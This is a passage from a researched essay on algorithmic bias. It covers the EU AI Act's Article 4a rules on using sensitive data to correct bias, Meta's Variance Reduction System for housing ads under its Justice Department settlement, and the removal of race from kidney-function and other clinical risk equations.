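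Article 9 has an exception for explicit consent, but a person who depends on the city for an income is hardly free to refuse. Article 9(2)(g) also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only with a basis in EU or national law. The AI Act of 2024 was meant to provide that basis. Its Article 10(5) would have let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it. Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU replaced it with a broader rule six days earlier.

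### Article 4a of the AI Act

The new rule, Article 4a, comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation's preamble declares that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest and refers to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

The first paragraph of Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where strictly necessary to meet their duty under the act to look for bias and correct it. The second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use such data only where strictly necessary to address bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

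Everyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet the same six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
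- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions suit a method like reweighting, which needs the attribute only during fitting, but not a model that needs each new applicant's ethnicity to produce a score, because the organisation would have to keep processing ethnicity after the correction. Article 4a therefore supports using ethnicity in fitting and testing much more clearly than using it in scoring. The article also covers only data processing, so it does not make it lawful to treat two applicants differently because of their ethnicity.

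The duty to delete makes it harder to detect bias that returns after a correction, as Smart Check illustrates. The city thought it had corrected the bias before the pilot, but the bias then came back in a different form. A city that had deleted its data on ethnicity after the correction would have had to collect them again to discover this.

The ban on access by other parties also makes outside audits harder. Lighthouse Reports never received individual records from Amsterdam. It designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals for each group. This protects applicants, but the auditor has to trust the city's figures. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

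The second paragraph of Article 4a does not require deployers to test their systems for bias, so those that prefer not to know can choose not to use the permission. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

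The Omnibus postponed the duty of providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. For systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, which would probably include a model like Smart Check, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless significant design changes bring them under the rules earlier.

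### The data protection authorities' objections

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. A joint opinion followed in January 2026 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported simpler rules but insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights. Pingen, in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, identifies the extension of access to sensitive data as one of their central concerns.

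Their concern is understandable, because Article 10(5) would have covered a limited set of developers, whereas the proposal gave almost any organisation that uses AI a reason to hold data on ethnicity or health. Such data can leak, and the organisation holding it can misuse it. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the two bodies recommended limiting the permission to cases where using the data is strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious".

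They got part of what they asked for. The Commission's proposal had required only that the processing be "necessary". The Parliament and the Council both raised this to "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). But the final text still covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system, and it requires only that the bias be likely to cause one of the listed harms, not that the risk be serious.

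## Housing advertisements on Facebook

Meta, Facebook's owner, has tried both strategies on one advertising system. From 2019 it stopped advertisers from using gender, age, postcode and similar traits to choose audiences for housing, job and credit ads. Large differences remained in which groups saw the ads. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to measure the sex and estimated race of the people who saw each housing ad, and to correct the mix of viewers while the ad was still running.

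An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, such as adults living near a flat. This is called targeting. Facebook then determines which of those people actually see the ad, which is called delivery. When a user's screen has space for an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the eligible ads, and its models favour those the user seems likely to respond to. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status in housing advertisements, and it can apply to both targeting and delivery.

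### The 2019 settlement

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers stop Black users from seeing housing ads. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, and others sued Facebook in March 2018 and settled a year later. Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode.

It also removed housing advertisers' access to targeting options connected with protected groups. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) kept this rule in force, and it excludes any option whose name describes a protected group or appears to be associated with one. Because the rule identifies proxies by name, an option with a neutral name can stay, however strongly it correlates with race.

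The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as its customers. The version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code or the "interested in" field. It could still use profession, field of study, region and online behaviour. Dwork and colleagues had warned in 2011 that deleting fields from a Facebook profile would not hide what the rest of the data revealed.

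### Testing the adjusted tool

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the adjusted tool produced more balanced audiences. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of gender, age or race. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience. To measure gender and age, they showed both audiences the same plain advertisement for Google's search engine and read the results from Facebook's statistics.

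When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the Lookalike audience were women, compared with 91.2% through the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, over 99% of the people who saw the ad through the Lookalike audience were men, compared with over 95% through the Special Ad audience. When it contained voters aged 18 to 24, the average age of the people who saw the ad was about 22 with either tool.

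Withholding gender had some effect. If Facebook had equal numbers of male and female users, the figures for the all-female list would mean that a woman was about 25 times as likely as a man to see the ad with the original tool, and 10 times as likely with the adjusted one. That is a large reduction, but the advertiser's audience would still be almost entirely women.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used its estimates of audience size. They measured how much an audience shrank when they excluded a list of 900,000 white voters, then repeated this with a list of 900,000 Black voters. In one example, Facebook could reach 81,000 people on the list of white voters. Excluding the list reduced the audience by 37,000, so the audience included about 46% of those voters.

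| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The racial gap in these audiences was no smaller with the adjusted tool. But when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the adjusted tool's audiences were slightly less skewed. Most audience members were not in the North Carolina voter records, so the results are only weak evidence about the audiences as a whole.

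Leaving out the traits helped so little because the tool's task is to find people who resemble those on a list. If everyone on the list is a woman, sex strongly predicts who belongs there, and without data on sex the tool uses any behaviour that differs between men and women as a proxy. The proxy effects were much smaller in New York's bail data, where race had little weight to begin with.

Real advertisers rarely have lists that are all male or all female, but many have unbalanced ones. Sapiezynski and colleagues imitated an employer looking for people like its own staff. They generated every possible Facebook staff email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, about 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. A job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience went to men 88% of the time, compared with 54% for an audience built from random American phone numbers.

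Facebook's ad delivery also skewed who saw the ads. With the same roughly balanced audience, an ad for supermarket jobs was shown to women 72% of the time, and an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence was shown to men 66% of the time. Changing the audience tool could not prevent this, because the difference arose in the ad auction. Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they found no breach of the settlement and that Facebook had apparently built the tool as agreed.

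In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule under the Fair Housing Act that would have given companies a defence against disparate impact claims if their model predicted a valid objective and did not rely on close proxies for protected traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues called this approach flawed because Special Ad Audiences left out the obvious inputs and still produced skewed audiences.

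### The Justice Department's case

On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and filed a settlement the same day. According to AJJCS's *Meta (formerly Facebook) Settles Fair Housing Complaint with DOJ* (2022), the complaint alleged disparate treatment because Meta classified users by protected traits. It also alleged disparate impact because Meta's algorithms affected users differently depending on their group.

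Under both claims, the platform was responsible for ad delivery. In the earlier lawsuit, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". It also relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others publish on them. Sapiezynski and colleagues thought a court might deny that protection if the platform's own tools materially contributed to illegal discrimination. The settlement did not resolve these questions, and Meta denied any wrongdoing.

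Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022. It also had to build a system, called the Variance Reduction System, to make the audience that saw each housing ad more similar to the audience eligible to see it. The complaint covered all seven traits protected by the act, but the system covers only sex and race or ethnicity.

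### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's engineers describe the design in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

The system first calculates a target audience mix for each ad. It counts users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, weighting each user by the number of ads they saw. If 1,000 eligible men saw 200 ads each and 1,000 eligible women saw 300 each, the target is 60% women. The target depends on the advertiser's choices, so if a landlord advertises only in a mostly white area, the system aims for a mostly white audience.

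It then measures who has seen the ad. Sex comes from users' profiles, and Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, assigning a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. The gap between the target and the actual mix is

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |target share − actual share|

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions, or displays of the ad, that would have to go to another group to meet the target. If the target is 50% women and the actual share is 60%, the variance is 10%. The term has a different meaning in statistics.

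To protect privacy, Meta counts impressions in batches and adds random noise to each group's count. The errors partly cancel out over many batches, so the noise matters most for ads with few impressions. Suppose the noise typically changes a count by 10 in a batch of 100 impressions, an error of 10%. After 25 batches, the typical error is about 50 in 2,500 impressions, or 2%. The noise can also make the wrong group appear underserved when an ad is close to its target.

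The final step adjusts the ad's bid. In Meta's auction, the ad with the highest total bid wins, and the system multiplies one part of that total:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

For example, an ad with a bid of 5 and a quality score of 2 has a total of 7 and loses to a rival with a total of 9. Multiplying its bid by 1.5 raises its total to 9.5, so it wins. Meta sets the bids for most advertisers within a fixed budget, so those advertisers do not see these changes.

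The model that chooses whether to raise a bid receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the direction of the ad's current gap for each group, but not the user's sex or race. In training, it learns which behaviour tends to bring the groups closer to the target. It is therefore designed to use the same redundant encoding that undermined Special Ad Audiences.

This disadvantages people whose behaviour is unusual for their group. Suppose an ad should go equally to men and women, but women receive only 40 of every 100 impressions. People with browsing habits typical of women receive 80% of the women's impressions and 20% of the men's. Doubling the ad's chance of appearing to everyone with those habits produces an even split. But if the total stays at 100, men with those habits now get about 17 impressions instead of 12, and women without them get fewer than 6 instead of 8. Lipton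 and colleagues found the same pattern in their hiring simulation.

Meta trained one model for sex and another for race, and it raises a bid only if both models indicate that it should. In the version that worked best in tests, it lowers the bid in all other cases. If an ad has reached too few women and too many Black users, Meta is therefore likely to lower the bid for someone whose behaviour resembles that of Black women. The system's targets treat sex and race separately, so they would not reveal the effect on Black women.

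In a two-week trial on Meta's platforms, this version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. A version that could only raise bids reduced that share by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

### Compliance targets and the reviewer's results

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%, with higher targets after the first stage. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. The figures below come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its October 2024 report of the same title. They cover ads with at least 300 impressions.

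| Ads within the limit | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But if Black users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience and none of them see it, the variance can still be exactly 10%, which is within the wider limit. The ad would fail the 5% limit, but more than two fifths of the ads in the table's last row are allowed to fail it.

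Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, much as Lighthouse Reports had to rely on Amsterdam's totals. It could confirm the arithmetic but had little means of checking the totals. It also created artificial data to test the effect of the privacy noise. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%, so on average it made Meta's results look worse. One artificial ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs with the same underlying data.

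### Reach and cost

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) was the first evaluation by researchers who ran their own ads. They bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched on the system. They could not leave the label off a real housing ad, so they advertised a hair product, golf, university courses, insurance and financial products instead. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, and the two ads in a pair went to separate audiences with the same demographic make-up.

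Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

Imana and colleagues did not know Meta's target mix, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that used the system. This estimate partly assumes that the system works. However, the mix of people on their lists whom Facebook had matched to accounts was almost the same as their estimate, which makes the result more credible.

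The ads labelled as housing reached a more balanced audience, but they reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. When labelled as housing, the hair-product ad, which Facebook tended to show to Black women, reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons by race or gender. Competition from other advertisers for the two audiences could explain some of the difference in any one pair. These were small campaigns for products other than housing, so the cost to a large housing advertiser may differ.

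The settlement does not prevent such losses, because its targets are based on impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give a small ad as much weight as a large one. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could in theory meet a target of 81% of ads while leaving most impressions unbalanced, though Imana and colleagues do not claim that it did.

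Imana and colleagues also tried splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single campaign using Meta's system. But the method explicitly chooses audiences by race and sex, which the settlement forbids housing advertisers to do. They suggest that Meta could split budgets itself using estimates of users' race and sex, but this would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment more directly than the current system does.

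In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), the advocacy organisation Upturn recommended that the platform ask users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of guessing which are relevant.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta wrote that the system "helps advance more equitable delivery of housing ads". It noted that the reviewer had verified its compliance, and it planned to extend the system to job and credit ads. The extension was voluntary and had no published targets. When Imana and colleagues tested a hair-product ad, Black users received 60–65% of impressions with no label, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with a job or credit label. The test used only one ad, repeated three times, but it suggests that Meta applied the system more weakly where the settlement did not require it.

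### After the settlement's term

When the parties agreed on the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. After that date, it no longer required Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the system.

If Meta has switched off its Variance Reduction System, a new federal case looks unlikely, because the government now gives disparate impact claims low priority. Housing organisations can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, as they did in 2018. They would have to measure ad delivery from outside the company, without the reports on sex and estimated race that the settlement required Meta to produce.

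## The race term in kidney function tests

For more than twenty years, laboratories in the United States openly used race to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked. In 2021 the country's main kidney organisations told them to stop. Doctors can measure kidney function directly, but the procedure is slow and few patients undergo it. Researchers could use these measurements to check the estimates made with and without race.

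### How the estimate works

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Doctors can measure GFR by injecting a tracer and recording how fast the kidneys remove it, but most patients get an estimate (eGFR) based on creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

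The first widely used equation appeared in 1999 and raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%. According to Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, its authors justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. A new equation in 2009 lowered the increase to 15.9%. For patients with raised creatinine, it is

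eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 mg/dl gets an estimate of 18.5 if he is not Black and 21.4 if he is.

That difference can affect when he gets a kidney. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls to 20. A white man of 50 reached that point at a creatinine level of about 3.4, and a Black man at about 3.8. If a Black patient's estimate was falling by 2 points a year, he would qualify about a year and a half later than a white patient with the same blood tests. A higher estimate could also delay his diagnosis and referral to a specialist.

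The race term reflected a real difference in the data. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that Black patients had creatinine levels 10.7% higher than other patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The same creatinine level therefore meant somewhat better kidney function, on average, in a Black patient.

### The options in 2021

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider the race term. Laboratories could delete the term from the 2009 equation, which would give everyone the value for non-Black patients. They could instead use an equation refitted without race, or add a second blood marker, the protein cystatin C, whose level did not differ by race among people with the same GFR.

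The group that developed the 2009 equation compared these options in 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The errors below are medians, and a plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
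| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C only, no race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Both markers, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Deleting the race term puts the whole error on Black patients. The refitted equation, which is a blind model, divides the error between the groups, but the gap between their errors is still 7.6 points. When the researchers varied the share of Black people in the fitting data from 31.5%, the division of the error changed but the gap did not.

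When race was left out, the exponent for raised creatinine moved only from −1.209 to −1.200, so raised creatinine hardly became a proxy for race. The equation lost the information that race had provided about creatinine, and none of its other inputs could make up for this. Adding cystatin C provided new information, which reduced the gap to 3 points and made the estimates more accurate in both groups than those of any equation based on creatinine alone.

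The 2009 equation was also somewhat inaccurate, overestimating GFR in Black participants by 3.7 points. That error disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, but the equation then underestimated GFR in everyone else.

All of these errors are small compared with the uncertainty in an individual's estimate. If a patient's true GFR is 20, an estimate within 30% of it can be from 14 to 26. With creatinine alone, the estimate is off by more than 30% for roughly one patient in eight.

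The task force told all American laboratories to adopt the refitted creatinine equation immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force judged the options on six criteria, including accuracy, the availability of the test and the consequences for care. Cystatin C would have been more accurate, but the test is relatively expensive and many laboratories do not offer it.

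The federation of European laboratories, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because Black people are a smaller share of Europe's population, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. A Black patient in Europe therefore gets the estimate that had the largest error in the American data. The federation also recommends using cystatin C more often.

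### Looking for a substitute for race

Hsu and colleagues tried to find out what the race term was a proxy for. They studied 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, of whom 458 were Black. They fitted equations on two thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest.

A creatinine equation that left out race underestimated GFR in Black patients by 4.0 points, compared with 1.1 points when race was included. The share of estimates within 10% of the measured value was 31% without race and 42% with it. Replacing race with the percentage of African genetic ancestry gave almost the same results as including race.

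They then tested the muscle explanation by adding height, body composition and the amount of creatinine in patients' urine to the equation. Being Black raised the estimate by 12.8% in the equation with race. The best combination of these measurements reduced that increase to 8.7%, accounting for about a third of it. These results partly support Obayemi and colleagues, who call the idea about muscle mass a misconception, but the results do not explain why creatinine differs.

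When cystatin C replaced creatinine and race was left out, the error for Black patients was 0.3 points, and 41% of estimates were within 10%. Adding race made no meaningful difference. The replacement worked even though nobody had identified what caused the difference in creatinine.

### Reclassified patients

When the research group applied the refitted equation to a national health survey, the estimated number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease rose from 4.6 million to 5.2 million, while the estimate for other adults fell from 25.2 million to 22.0 million. Using both markers would give estimates of 4.4 million and 23.7 million, respectively. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* mentions a similar fall in an analysis of 1.6 million Swedish adults.

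A new diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but it can also be wrong. The refitted equation underestimates GFR in Black patients on average, so some of the 600,000 newly diagnosed probably do not have the disease. Some of the 3.2 million other adults who no longer count as ill probably still have it.

The change also affects which drugs patients can take. Doctors should not prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, to someone with an eGFR below 30. A Black man of 50 whose old estimate was 32 now has one of about 29 and would have to stop taking it. The drug's US label also advises against starting it when the eGFR is between 30 and 45. A white man of 50 whose old estimate was 43 now has one of about 46 and could start. Clinical trials that set a minimum eGFR will gain and lose participants in the same way. There is much less evidence on how often this has happened than on transplants.

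### Corrected waiting times

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, required the race-free estimate for kidney listings from July 2022. This change did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. In January 2023 the network gave transplant centres a year to find these patients and backdate their waiting time to the date when a race-free estimate would first have been 20 or lower.

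Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effects of the change on 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. According to HealthDay, a medical news service, 21,119 candidates had received a correction by June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the median gain was 1.7 years and that the average wait nationally is three to five years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off.

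A levelling-off is to be expected when lost time is repaid only once. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund made this point in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, and added that the gain had not reduced transplants for other groups. That is plausible, because the overall transplant rate rose during the study. But the number of available kidneys is fixed at any moment, so moving some candidates up the list must have made others wait longer than they otherwise would have.

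At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of the 274 Black patients who were candidates for a correction received one. The corrections credited them with a total of 298 years of waiting time, ranging from one month to 21 years per patient. Of the others, 104 had no suitable laboratory record that the centre could find, nine had died, 26 had left the list and 26 already had a new kidney. The correction depended on old blood tests, so it was least useful to people who had seen doctors rarely or in many different places. In 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed monitoring whether centres keep making the corrections (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

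The policy calculates lost time by comparing two estimates of GFR, without measuring it directly. If the equation with race was more accurate for some of these patients, their GFR was still above 20 on the date from which their wait now counts. The comparison of equations in 4,050 people included only 14 Black participants with a measured GFR below 30, far too few to establish which equation is better near the threshold. The strongest argument for the correction is therefore equal treatment, because two patients with the same blood tests now join the list at the same time.

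### The cost of discarding information

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues that the wider movement to remove race from medicine would harm patients of all races. A clinician choosing care for a patient can assess risk from the patient's record and race, or from the record alone. A clinician who knows the patient's race can always ignore it, so knowing it can't make the best achievable result worse. Using it improves that result whenever the best care differs by race among patients with the same record.

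Suppose a treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%. Among patients with the same record, the risk is 6% in group A and 12% in group B, and the groups are the same size. A blind model predicts 9% for everyone, so nobody receives the treatment. This harms the patients in B but not those in A, who would not have received it anyway. Manski's reasoning shows that no group gains from discarding race, which is weaker than his claim that every group is harmed.

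Manski replies to several common arguments against using race. One is that race is a social category, not a biological one. He answers that a prediction needs only a statistical association, and that doctors ask about relatives with breast cancer without knowing how much of the added risk comes from genes rather than a shared environment. Another is that many patients find the practice offensive. He knows of no research on how many do, or on how much accuracy they would give up to avoid it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) repeats that this is unknown.

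His argument assumes that the predictions are accurate and that one patient's care does not affect another's. The second assumption does not hold for transplants, because a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to others.

### How many decisions change

Manski's reasoning does not show how large the loss is. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using national survey data on about 18,000 adults. Their blind model predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of white patients with a predicted risk of 2%. The errors remained when the researchers added family history, waist size, income, insurance and several other inputs.

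To value these errors, Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at 1 and the benefit of finding a case at 70:

net benefit of screening = 70 × risk − 1

Screening is worthwhile if the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. If screening costs $100 in money and time, an Asian patient with a true risk of 2% loses $40 on average by not being screened. A white patient with a true risk just under 1.5% gains or loses almost nothing from screening.

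| Group | Same decision with and without race | Average gain from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The average gain for the whole population was about $1.50 per person. Most people are too far from the threshold for race to change the decision, and for those close enough, screening is only slightly better or slightly worse than not screening. New York's bail simulations had a similar result, because the defendants on whom two models disagreed were usually close to the cut-off.

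Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. At least 95% of people would receive the same decision with or without race. For heart disease, using race added 2 units of benefit per 10,000 people to the 388 that a blind model already provided, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who needs it. They derived the blind predictions by averaging each aware model's predictions over the racial mix of people with the same record, rather than by fitting new models. The insurance formula defines the unawareness price in the same way. The results therefore assume that the aware models are correct.

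The gain from using race is larger when care is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could have statins, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533. People near the cut-off would then be well above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so a mistake would harm them much more. Coots and colleagues give organ transplants as an example of such rationing. Their finding that race matters little for diabetes screening is therefore not a reason to think it mattered little for kidney patients.

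### Unequal medical records

A model can also use race to adjust how much weight it gives its other inputs. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, 2024) studied the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer than white participants, but were less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether a relative had had it.

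In a model without race, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. When Zink and colleagues added race to the model, with a separate weight on family history for each group, the figure was 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The single figure was therefore too low for white participants and too high for Black participants, much as in the college example, where test scores meant different things for different groups.

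Using race also raised the predicted risk of Black participants with no reported family history, whose risk the race-blind model had underestimated. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware model. Removing race from such a tool could therefore reduce the number of Black patients offered screening. Overall accuracy improved slightly when race was included, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

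Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to unreported family history, but missing reports alone cannot explain it. If family history raises risk by 80%, and half of the 12% of people who have it do not report it, those who do report it will still have a risk about 71% higher than everyone else. A figure close to zero must also have another cause, such as incorrect reports, a real difference between the groups, or chance. The aware model predicts better whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a hospital that wants to fix the problem by asking better questions.

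*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the completeness of family history in the records of 522,105 primary care patients differed by race, ethnicity, sex and language.

### Measuring the causes instead

Replying to Manski in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, Briggs (2022) objects that race differs from other inputs because it may be associated with an outcome, but only as a proxy for many other possible explanations. If the real causes are diet, poverty, pollution or particular genes, a model that measures them will be more accurate for individuals than one that adjusts everyone in a group by the same amount.

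Cystatin C is the best evidence for this view, since it made race unnecessary in the kidney equation. But other replacements worked less well. Body measurements reduced the race term by only a third in Hsu and colleagues' data, and about ten more inputs did not correct the diabetes model. Until someone finds a good replacement, removing race makes the model less accurate, and Manski's argument still applies.

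Using race also has drawbacks that his calculation leaves out. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to ask or guess whether each patient was "Black, White, or other" before a computer would calculate the risk of heart disease. The American Heart Association has since published equations that don't use race. Coots and colleagues suggest that if asking about race reduces patients' trust, the clinical gain may be too small to justify asking. That seems right for diabetes screening in most groups, though less clearly for Asian patients.

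### The law on clinical algorithms

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to apply this ban explicitly to clinical algorithms. The final rule, issued in May 2024, requires hospitals and other recipients of federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care tools use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They had until May 2025 to comply.

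The rule does not ban race as an input. It also covers age and sex, which remain in the 2021 kidney equation, so a hospital still has to review that equation. It is unclear how actively the department now enforces the rule.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr thinks existing law already goes further. In *Statistical Discrimination* (2023), she argues that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let even accurate statistics about a group justify treating an individual differently by race or sex. Several statutes forbid racial discrimination in health care, and the Constitution also binds public hospitals, about a quarter of the total. She considers medical norms plainly illegal if they make it harder for a Black patient to get care than for a white patient with the same symptoms.

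Starr's main example is the National Football League's concussion settlement with more than 20,000 former players. The settlement allowed doctors to compare each player's test scores with the normal range for his race. The range for Black players was lower, so a score that qualified a white player for compensation could count as normal for a Black one. In 2021, after two players sued, the league agreed to end the practice. The federal Bureau of Prisons also used the race term in kidney tests when Black prisoners with kidney disease asked for early release on medical grounds, and one of them sued in 2022. When Starr wrote, no court had ruled on whether such adjustments are lawful in ordinary medical care.

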